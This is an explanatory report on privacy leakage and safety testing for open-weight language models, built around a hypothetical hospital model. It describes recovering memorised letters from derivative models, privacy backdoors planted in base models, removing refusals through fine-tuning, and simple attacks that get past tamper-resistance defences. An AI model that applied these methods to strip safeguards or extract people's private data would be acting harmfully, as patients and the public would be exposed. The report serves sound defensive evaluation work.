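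The long matches are much harder to dispute. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of more than 50 words, and Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and that fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce memorised text. It remains unclear how much of a typical book a model would reproduce. Cooper estimates that generating the text for the experiment cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

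In Llama's case, an attacker could download the base model, which reproduces more of the books than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning adds the most risk when a developer publishes only a version whose later training hid the text. Anyone with the weights can try to recover that text, which puts the people in the original data at risk. The developer is best placed to test for this before release because it has the training records.

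### Comparing a derivative with its base

For people in the fine-tuning data, the main problem is that the base model is usually public. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019) compared language models before and after an update and extracted detailed information about the changed training data from the differences. At the time, this mainly concerned companies that updated their own models, but with open weights anyone can make the comparison.

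Dividing the clinic version's probability for a phrase by the hospital model's cancels most of what the two models have in common. Suppose that after "the patient went home", the hospital model gives "in good condition" a probability of 60% and the clinic version gives it 63%. The ratio is 1.05, so the phrase reveals little about the clinic's letters. But if, after "referred to", the hospital model gives the name of a small sleep laboratory a probability of 0.001% and the clinic version gives it 2%, the ratio is 2,000, which suggests that the laboratory appears in the clinic's letters.

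*Diff Mining* (2026) applies this idea to many texts and ranks the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, which indicates what the model learned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recovers specific facts that researchers had put into the fine-tuning data. The method needs the output probabilities of both models but not their weights, and it starts from vague opening text, so the user does not need to know what the data was about. It also revealed a fictional person whom nobody had meant to include, but whom the language model that wrote the training texts had repeatedly invented. If a model were fine-tuned on a clinic's letters, the method might reveal the doctor who signs most of them in the same way.

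Someone with both sets of weights can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent used these differences to work out what a model had been fine-tuned for. It did about as well when the researchers gave it the base model instead of the chat version they had fine-tuned. An attacker therefore doesn't need the derivative's exact parent and may be able to use an earlier relative.

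These studies used narrow fine-tuning, where many of the training texts cover the same few things. A single patient's letter in a varied collection should leave a much weaker trace. The base model is also an imperfect comparison because training makes similar texts outside the training set more predictable too, as Banaei and colleagues found with scientific papers.

Models memorise data easily during fine-tuning. *Position* (2025) gives three reasons: the datasets are smaller, the model passes over them more often, and it has trained on them most recently. The risk can also vary greatly between people. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether some patients were in the training data, although the attack barely beat chance on average.

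The makers of a derivative can reduce the leak. *TRAP* reports that stopping training early removes much of it, but not all. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares four countermeasures and finds that methods applied after training generally balance privacy and usefulness more reliably. Differential privacy sometimes reduced the leak more, but its results were unstable and it could make the model less useful. The paper also shows that a model can memorise personal details that appear only in its training inputs and never in the answers it learns to give.

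The maker of a derivative could test for all this before publishing, since it has the new data and both models. The hospital group's own model is a derivative of a public language model, so its testers could have compared the two in year 0, but they did not. The comparison is even easier for an adapter, because the published file contains only the difference from the base model.

### Reconstructing an unpublished base from its derivatives

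Some developers keep the original version of a model private and publish only versions fine-tuned to behave more safely, assuming that nobody can recover the original from them. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows that this assumption can be wrong. The researchers recovered the original weights themselves, not just a model that behaved similarly, from a small number of versions fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method.

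LoRA makes this possible because it restricts each change to a simple pattern, even though the change can alter every weight in a table. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights, but a typical LoRA change to it may depend on only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

If only one fine-tuned version is published, nobody can tell which part of each weight comes from the base model and which from fine-tuning. Subtracting one version's weights from another's cancels the base and leaves a mixture of the two versions' fine-tuning changes. A third version helps separate them. A pattern that appears both when B is subtracted from A and when C is subtracted from A most likely belongs to A's change. Subtracting that change from A leaves the base model's weights.

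This recovery method works only if the changes in the fine-tuned versions are simple and differ from one another. If every version contains the same change, comparing them cannot separate it from the base. Full fine-tuning can also leave the weights close to the original. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models efficiently, found only minor differences between Llama 3.1 8B and three of its fine-tuned versions, but much larger ones between Llama and Mistral models. However, a small change is harder to remove exactly if it has no simple pattern. In 2024, the researchers who developed the method knew of no developer that had published several versions of a large model made safer with LoRA, so the danger was still mostly in the future.

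Where the method works, it exposes people in the original data. Suppose the hospital group had kept its model private and published versions for four departments, each with its own built-in LoRA change that stopped it from reproducing letters. Someone could download all four, rebuild the private model and run extraction attacks on it. Only the hospital group could check beforehand how close the reconstruction comes to the original, because nobody else has it. The group would have to repeat the check before publishing each new version, since a third release can expose what the first two did not.

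### Base models built to leak later training data

The privacy of people in the fine-tuning data also depends on who supplied the base model. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed that an attacker can tamper with a model's weights before others download it, so that when they fine-tune the model, it stores individual training examples that the attacker can later reconstruct. They demonstrated this on several kinds of model, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

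They also found that tampering with the base model weakens the practical protection of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect a model. Developers often accept a loose limit because known attacks reveal much less than it allows. With a tampered base model, an attack can reveal nearly as much as the limit allows, so a loose limit no longer gives much protection.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a tampered base model that makes membership inference on the fine-tuning data much more precise. The attack works on both image and language models. An attacker could spread such a model by uploading a modified copy of a popular one, so the paper recommends that developers publish checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so it reveals a tampered copy. It doesn't help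 if the original publisher did the tampering.

The attacker must supply the base model and later get access to the fine-tuned version, which is easy if its maker publishes the weights. Whoever fine-tunes the model needs to test for a backdoor, which is difficult. A privacy test of the base model finds no leak of the new data, because the model hasn't been trained on that data yet. A standard attack on the fine-tuned version may also miss the leak, because it doesn't use what the attacker knows about the tampering.

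The hospital group took this risk when it downloaded its base model in year 0. If someone had tampered with that model, all 200,000 letters could be at risk, even though the testers recovered nothing. The clinic took the same risk when it downloaded the hospital model, and the risk was greater if it got its copy from somewhere other than the hospital group.

### The hospital model's derivatives

The five derivatives of the hospital model differ in whose data they could expose and in who has the records to test for it:

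| Derivative | People it could expose | Who has the records for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic version | The hospital group's patients and the clinic's own | The group for its patients, the clinic for its own |
| Billing adapter | Patients in the notes that the software firm used, even if the adapter only gives codes | The software firm |
| Chat merge | The hospital group's patients, if their letters survived the merge | The hospital group |
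| Laptop version | Nobody new, because quantization adds no training data | The hospital group |
| Student model | Patients whose details appeared in the hospital model's answers | The hospital group |

The clinic version is the hardest to assess because the clinic cannot look for the hospital group's letters, which it has never seen. The group can look for them, but only if it knows that the clinic version exists and can get access to it.

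The group could have prepared for this in year 0 by fine-tuning a copy of its model on letters from another hospital. It could then have repeated the extraction test on letters from the original training set and on similar letters that were not in that set. If the copy reproduced more of the original training letters than the original model did, but no more of the other letters, the fine-tuning would have brought memorised text back. This test can't cover every later derivative, but it would have covered one of the most likely ones.

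Later data leaks also make fine-tuning attacks stronger. In *Sleeping Secrets*, the attack without real records raised recovery from 21% to 30% on OPT-1.3B, an older language model. Training on 50 real records raised it to 69.7%. If a few dozen of the hospital group's original letters became public in year 2, an attacker could fine-tune the model on them to look for the rest.

Fine-tuned versions can also expose patients whose data was never used in training. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde et al., 2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, for example to make a model more helpful, can make it mishandle information that users give it. Such models passed personal details to outside tools when they shouldn't have, or carried them over from one conversation to another. This happened in six models that still did well on standard safety tests, so the clinic would have to check for it separately,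 for example by testing whether details from one patient's notes appear in another patient's letter.

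## Can a privacy guarantee hold whatever data appears later?

The hospital group's testers could only try the attacks they knew, with the outside data they had in year 0. Differential privacy changes how a developer trains the model to put a mathematically proven limit on what any attack can reveal about one record. The limit doesn't depend on the attacker's data, skill or computers, so it still applies when those improve. However, the guarantee covers less than the word "private" suggests, and the training makes the model less accurate.

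### The definition and the training method

Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different weights. Differential privacy compares the results that training could give with a certain record in the data and without it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, state the usual condition:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

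- A is the training procedure.
- D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one record replaced, for example by a blank.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that complete a certain letter correctly. Pr[A(D) ∈ S] is the probability that training on D gives one of them.
- ε (epsilon) sets how much one record may change that probability. The largest allowed factor is e^ε, where e is about 2.718.
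- δ (delta) is a small extra probability on top of that factor. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The condition must hold for every record and every set of results, and also with D and D′ swapped. Suppose that, without a patient's letter in the training data, 1% of training runs would produce a model that completes the letter correctly. If ε = 2 and δ = 0, including the letter can raise this to at most 7.4%. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could change the probability of any result, so the model could learn nothing from the data.

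The value of δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each of 200,000 letters with probability 0.001, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001 but would expose about 200 letters.

Ordinary training computes how each example in a batch should change the weights, then applies the average change. The usual private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), limits the size of each example's change and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit.

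Suppose the limit is 1 and the noise is typically about 0.6. An unusual letter that would have moved a weight by 40 contributes at most 1 to the batch's total, and the noise partly hides that. A pattern that 10,000 letters share can contribute up to 10,000, so the model still learns it. The computer also draws each batch at random, so an attacker doesn't know which steps used the letter. The developer calculates ε and δ for all the steps together.

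### Why new data and new attacks do not break the limit

The definition covers every possible attacker because it limits how much a record can change the model itself. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compared the conclusions an attacker would draw from the real result with those the attacker would draw if one record had been left out. They proved that for a small ε, the two sets of conclusions are nearly the same, whatever else the attacker knows, including a list that thieves publish in year 2.

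The limit also holds after any later processing that doesn't use the private data again. Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on other data and gets a version that reveals a diagnosis. Only certain original models would have led to such a version. The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of getting one of those models, so it also limits how much that record can change the probability of getting the revealing version. The same argument applies to merging, quantization and distillation.

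The guarantee also covers attacks, because an attack is a calculation on the weights. Fine-tuning that revives forgotten text cannot exceed the guarantee's limit, even if the attacker fine-tunes on other patients' leaked letters. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can make an attack nearly as strong as the limit allows, but even then the attack cannot exceed the limit.

Attack tests can only show that the model leaks at least a certain amount. Differential privacy limits how much the model can leak, and no later attack can exceed that limit if the developer carried out the training correctly.

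### What an epsilon of 2 allows

For pure differential privacy, the limit on an attacker's suspicion is easiest to calculate in odds. A suspicion of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a suspicion of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. After seeing the model, the attacker's odds that it was trained on a certain record can be at most:

odds after = e^ε × odds before

With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If a second model is trained on the same records with ε = 2, the epsilons add up to 4 and the factor becomes about 55.

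| Suspicion before seeing any model | Highest possible after one release (ε = 2) | Highest possible after two releases (total ε = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 30% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

The 30% row corresponds to the stolen appointment list. The attacker's test in that example had a detection rate 100 times its false-alarm rate. For a model with ε = 2, that ratio can be at most 7.4, so the attacker's suspicion could rise to at most 76% instead of 98%. But the list alone had already raised it from 1% to 30%, and no training method could have prevented that.

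The calculation needs an assumption about the other records. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* traces the limit on the odds to earlier work on a "strong adversary", who knows every record except the target's. Someone who knows fewer of those records may learn more from the model, because records can be related. For example, if two sisters always attend the same clinic, evidence about one sister's letter is also evidence about the other's.

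The table is also exact only for δ = 0, whereas DP-SGD normally needs a positive δ. For positive δ, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) mentions earlier results on what an attacker could conclude, but they apply only when ε is below 1/4. The detection rate is still at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. A δ of one in a billion makes almost no difference to a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand.

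Derivatives add to the total epsilon only if their makers use the private records again. If a clinic fine-tunes the hospital model on its own patients' letters, the limit for the hospital group's patients stays the same. If the group trains a new adapter on its old letters and publishes it, the adapter's epsilon counts towards the total. Adding the epsilons is the simplest safe rule, and more careful accounting can give a lower total. If the group trains the adapter without differential privacy, its patients no longer have any limit.

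### VaultGemma, an open-weight model with a guarantee

Google published VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, in September 2025. Google used differential privacy throughout the main training, not only for fine-tuning. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10, or about one in nine billion. For this guarantee, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, while short documents share one.

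To test memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. Google found no matches, even when it allowed differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had reproduced some of its training text.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi object that samples chosen this way probably include few passages that occur often, which are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. They tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma continued 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model trained on similar data without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the rates were 9.8% and 13.6%.

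Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they couldn't check which passages it contained or how often they appeared. But some matches are hard to explain as guesses. For example, given half of a long random-looking code, the model produced the other half. These matches don't contradict the guarantee, which limits the influence of a single sequence, not the combined influence of many copies. In response to 200 prompts asking for contact details, the model twice gave information that matched real people, which the researchers rightly don't treat as proof of memorisation.

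The loss in performance is large. The scores below come from the technical report, with GPT-2 as an older model of similar size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
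| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

The announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) compares the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training also needs very large batches, so that the added noise is small compared with what the examples have in common. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each, and Google trained it on 2,048 specialised chips.

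In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in Wikipedia-style articles written by language models. On science topics, an automatic checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles used for checking did not exist when its training ended.

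Their fine-tuning experiment matters more for a hospital. They trained an older model, GPT-J, on new articles about AI. The share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy, but only to 33.8% with ε = 16. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, no better than before the fine-tuning. The models filled gaps in what they had learned with false statements, which would be dangerous in a discharge letter. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, but the judges also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text.

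As of October 2026, VaultGemma doesn't seem to have a larger successor. Google's more recent work focuses on private fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents tools for protecting the data that a company adds to an existing model. Private fine-tuning costs less than private training from scratch but leaves the original model's training data unprotected. If the hospital group had used differential privacy when it fine-tuned its public base model, the guarantee would have covered only the discharge letters.

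### Repeated facts and the choice of record

The guarantee weakens when the same information occurs in several records. If it occurs in k records, the epsilon is k times as large. Google's sampling could include a document in VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a passage with seven copies, the epsilon is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million, so a suspicion of 1% could in theory rise to 99.99%. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the proof no longer rules out a large one.

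Nobody can say in general how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and found that, with an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those repeated 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma appears to have memorised repeated passages despite its much lower epsilon, probably because its huge batches made the noise relatively small. A low epsilon alone therefore doesn't rule out memorisation of repeated text.

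For medical data, what counts as one record can determine whether the guarantee is meaningful. If each letter is one record and ε = 2, a chronically ill patient with 12 letters has a total epsilon of 24, which is practically no limit. The group could instead treat all of a patient's letters as one record and limit their combined influence. Sinha and McKenna also recommend per-user protection where it is clear which data belongs to whom. This protection requires more noise or more patients for the same epsilon.

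Even a patient-level guarantee doesn't prevent harm from general knowledge. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of an insurer that learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung disease, then raises premiums for all smokers, including those who took no part in the study. A model with perfect protection for every patient could still help someone infer that a person has diabetes from a mention of insulin.

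### Errors that attacks can expose

The proof applies to the training procedure on paper, but the code may not follow it. A programmer might limit a batch's average change instead of each example's change, and one unusual letter could then still have a large influence. The calculation can also assume that batches were drawn differently than they were. Sinha and McKenna report that Google's team first loaded the data in uniform batches and later switched to random sampling to get a better guarantee with less noise. If a developer used uniform batches but calculated epsilon for random ones, the published figure could be too low.

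An audit looks for such errors by testing the claimed limit with attacks. Testers train many models with and without a planted record and measure how often an attack tells them apart. Suppose the attack detects the record in 10% of the models trained on it and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. The ratio is 100, so epsilon must be at least ln(100), or about 4.6, if delta is small enough to ignore. If the developer claimed an epsilon of 2, and the testers trained enough models to rule out chance, the claim is wrong. The claim could still be wrong even if the attack failed.

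Outsiders can hardly carry out this kind of audit on VaultGemma. They would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training, and the published weights alone don't show how much noise Google added. Google has released JAX-Privacy, the software library whose components it used for VaultGemma. According to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, the library includes auditing tools, so other developers can at least check their own training. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives advice on judging claims of differential privacy.

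### What the hospital group would still have to re-assess

Suppose the group had trained its model with ε = 2 per patient in year 0. Neither the stolen list nor the stronger attack would require it to recalculate that limit by year 2. The clinic version, the chat merge, the laptop version and the student model wouldn't either, provided their makers never used the group's letters. The billing adapter might, because the software firm could have trained it on notes from one of the group's hospitals.

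To keep the total epsilon up to date, the group would need a record of everything it had published from the letters, including adapters and statistics. It would also have to recheck its training code whenever someone found an error in the library it had used. If the real epsilon turned out to be 6 instead of 2, the group could correct the code for the next model, but the copies already downloaded would still have an epsilon of 6.

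New outside data could also show that the group had chosen the wrong unit for its guarantee. A mother's letter and her newborn's letter describe the same birth, so a guarantee for each patient separately gives weaker protection to details that appear in both. Attack tests would still help find such repeated information, as they did for VaultGemma.

Google's model card *vaultgemma 1b* lists fine-tuning on healthcare data as an intended use, but the privacy guarantee covers only the data Google used for the original training. Likewise, if a clinic fine-tuned a private hospital model without adding noise, the original guarantee would not cover the clinic's patients, who would need protection of their own.

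The group would also have to ask whether an epsilon of 2 was still low enough. Once the stolen list had raised an attacker's starting suspicion, the same epsilon would allow the attacker's final suspicion to reach 76% instead of 7%, and a patient might reasonably find that unacceptable.

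## Can tests before release predict what others will do with the weights?

Safety testing can't set a limit on risk the way differential privacy does. Developers can only try to get a model to do dangerous work and report how far they got. The hospital group's testers didn't try very hard, because they stopped once the model had refused nearly every request for help with poisons. They also tested the model only as released, although anyone who downloads it can change it.

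### Why a test of the released version gives only a lower bound

A capability test produces a score, such as the share of difficult biology questions that a model answers correctly. Three such scores matter here. C(released) is the score of the published model, C(tested) is the best score that the testers reach with any modification they try, and C(max) is the best score that anyone with a given budget could reach. They always stand in this order:

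C(released) ≤ C(tested) ≤ C(max)

Testers can leave the model unmodified, so their best result, C(tested), is at least as high as the released model's. They try only some of the modifications available to an attacker, so C(tested) may be lower than C(max), the best result an attacker could get. Worst-case testing tries to bring C(tested) as close as possible to C(max), but nobody knows how large the remaining gap is.

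The first two scores can differ widely. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. One test asks for long answers about how someone might create a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

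In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it for biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap grew with model size. One likely reason is that a model that refuses everything scores near zero at any size, while a large model can do more than a small one once the refusals are removed. The same refusal rate is therefore less reassuring for a large model than for a small one.

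Some developers leave malicious fine-tuning out of their tests because they assume that malicious users are not experts in language models. But these users do not need expertise once an expert has published a modified version, and Wallace and colleagues point to several "uncensored" versions of open models that people have already shared.

Testing modified versions of a model can even help predict attacks that don't change the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked protected models through prompts and by changing the weights or activations. They found that a model's resistance to many attacks depended on only a few underlying factors, and that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks they had held back. An assessor can thus learn something about prompts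 that nobody has tried on the model yet. But the held-back attacks were existing ones, so the result is less certain to apply to future methods.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the level its safety policy defines as High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

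Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the means to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train the finished one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers.

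The researchers first trained the model further until it refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols that contained mistakes, and improved its use of a web browser.

The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, in a version that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a score under o3's counted as reassuring. The results below combine the study with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

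| Biology test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts and about level with the other open-weight models |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
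| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

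The comparison was uneven, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, and in its own tests it gave them no browser. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. But the study doesn't show how dangerous the rivals would become with the same fine-tuning and a browser, so it doesn't measure the worst case for open-weight models as a group.

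For cybersecurity, the researchers used competition challenges in which a player must break into a practice program to find a hidden code. They trained the model on 264 of them and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They gave the model a terminal with standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.

With 12 attempts at each professional challenge, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five practice networks, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model failed unless it received hints.

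Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. More training on hacking challenges did not fix these mistakes, but better software around the model might prevent some of them without changing the weights.

The researchers also estimated what persistence would achieve. They adapted the formula for repeated attempts that also applies to training-data extraction:

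chance of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α is below 1 if attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If p = 0.1 and α = 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, so the chance of at least one success is 65% instead of almost 100%. The researchers fitted the curve to the real results and estimated from it that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone who searches published code for flaws on a private computer, but probably not for someone who has to stay unnoticed in a live network.

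OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might contribute slightly to biological capabilities but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

### What the gpt-oss test assumed

The test can only support a conclusion about the conditions that OpenAI chose:

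| Condition | As tested in 2025 | Outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skilled, with millions of dollars for computing | A company or government that spends far more |
| Data | Fairly small collections of biology questions and hacking challenges | Larger collections, previously unknown flaws in real software, the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out |
| Tools | A browser or a terminal, with simple software around the model | Several agents that divide the work, specialised software |
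| Rival models | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking, o3 | Every later model |
| Danger level | OpenAI's own threshold for High | A stricter or differently defined threshold |

The list of rival models went out of date before OpenAI finished its assessment. OpenAI had at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released their models, and after adding these to the comparison, OpenAI found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, the same weights might have looked like a larger advance.

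METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining concern was OpenAI's threshold for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the result on the fourth, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in published protocols, mattered a great deal. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model scored below the experts on that test, but not how much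 higher it would have had to score to be classified as High.

METR also describes a case that OpenAI had excluded from the test. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the result, without anyone intending harm. Someone with far less money could then continue from the start-up's version. The test's budget limits what one attacker spends, so it doesn't account for the combined spending of people who build on each other's versions.

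Wallace and colleagues name further limits. Most of their tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult. They concentrated on reinforcement learning and did not train the model on the documents OpenAI had removed from its original data. They also considered only test scores, though how easily people can run or fine-tune a model may matter too.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

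Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and handles text, images and sound. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capabilities. One of the four, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity.

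The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also asked whether the model's range of inputs or the ease of adapting it could make a harmful capability easier to use, a question it could not answer from OpenAI's scores. Ease of use depends partly on hardware. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of memory on specialised chips, while gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 GB. This prevents some attackers from running the full model, but others can rent the machines.

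Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) provides much thinner evidence than OpenAI has published. It reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusals, but the other eight models in its comparison all scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. The test barely distinguishes between these models, and an attacker would remove the refusals anyway.

The company built versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model can do without safeguards, but it didn't publish their scores, which would be more informative. It also describes only suppressing refusals, not the additional training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Readers can only take the company's conclusion on trust because they can't see how far above or below the rival models Inkling scored.

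Both companies concluded that their model added little to what was already available, but they compared it with different models. Kimi K2 was among the strongest open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison. Less than a year later, the Inkling model card listed Kimi K2's successors, K2.5 and K2.6, along with newer models from DeepSeek and Z.AI. A model released in 2026 can therefore be more capable than one released in 2025 and still be found to pose low marginal risk. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well.

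### Which safeguards survive modification

A developer could worry less about the attacker's budget if the safeguards were hard to remove. Tamper resistance is how much training time, data, money or skill it takes to remove them. Training a model to refuse, the usual safeguard, provides very little tamper resistance. When OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, the model lost almost none of its general ability.

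Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could damage a model's safety training, though less than harmful data did. Thinking Machines Lab cites later research which found that much of this training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which may help explain its fragility. A clinic that fine-tunes the hospital model on ordinary letters could therefore publish a version that refuses less, and would find out only by repeating the poison questions.

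**Unlearning** is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, but a model can stop showing knowledge that its weights still contain. The Enron addresses, for example, came back after a little fine-tuning. Explicit unlearning of addresses held up better in *Sleeping Secrets*, but dangerous technical knowledge is probably harder to remove, because it is connected to other knowledge of chemistry or biology that the model needs to be useful for ordinary science.

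Questioning an unlearned model isn't enough to tell whether its knowledge is hidden or lost. A better test is to fine-tune it alongside a matched model that never had the knowledge and compare their answers, as with the email addresses. Few people can run this comparison because it requires a second model trained without the material. Everyone else can use tampering attacks like those of Che and colleagues, although a failed attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

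In **tamper-resistant training**, the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune a safeguard away and adjusts the weights so that these attempts make little progress. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied their method to refusals and to knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They described it as the first to withstand rigorous attack tests, but limited the claim to the tests they had considered.

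In the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that evaluations of such defences can mislead. A defence trained against certain attacks will do well against them, so a test with similar attacks will make it look stronger than it is.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past recent defences with simple, well-known attacks that don't involve any fine-tuning. On three standard tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The developers of the defences had assumed that an attacker would have to teach the model harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. But a large language model has already picked up a good deal of harmful knowledge from its original training data, so an attacker may only need to get it out.

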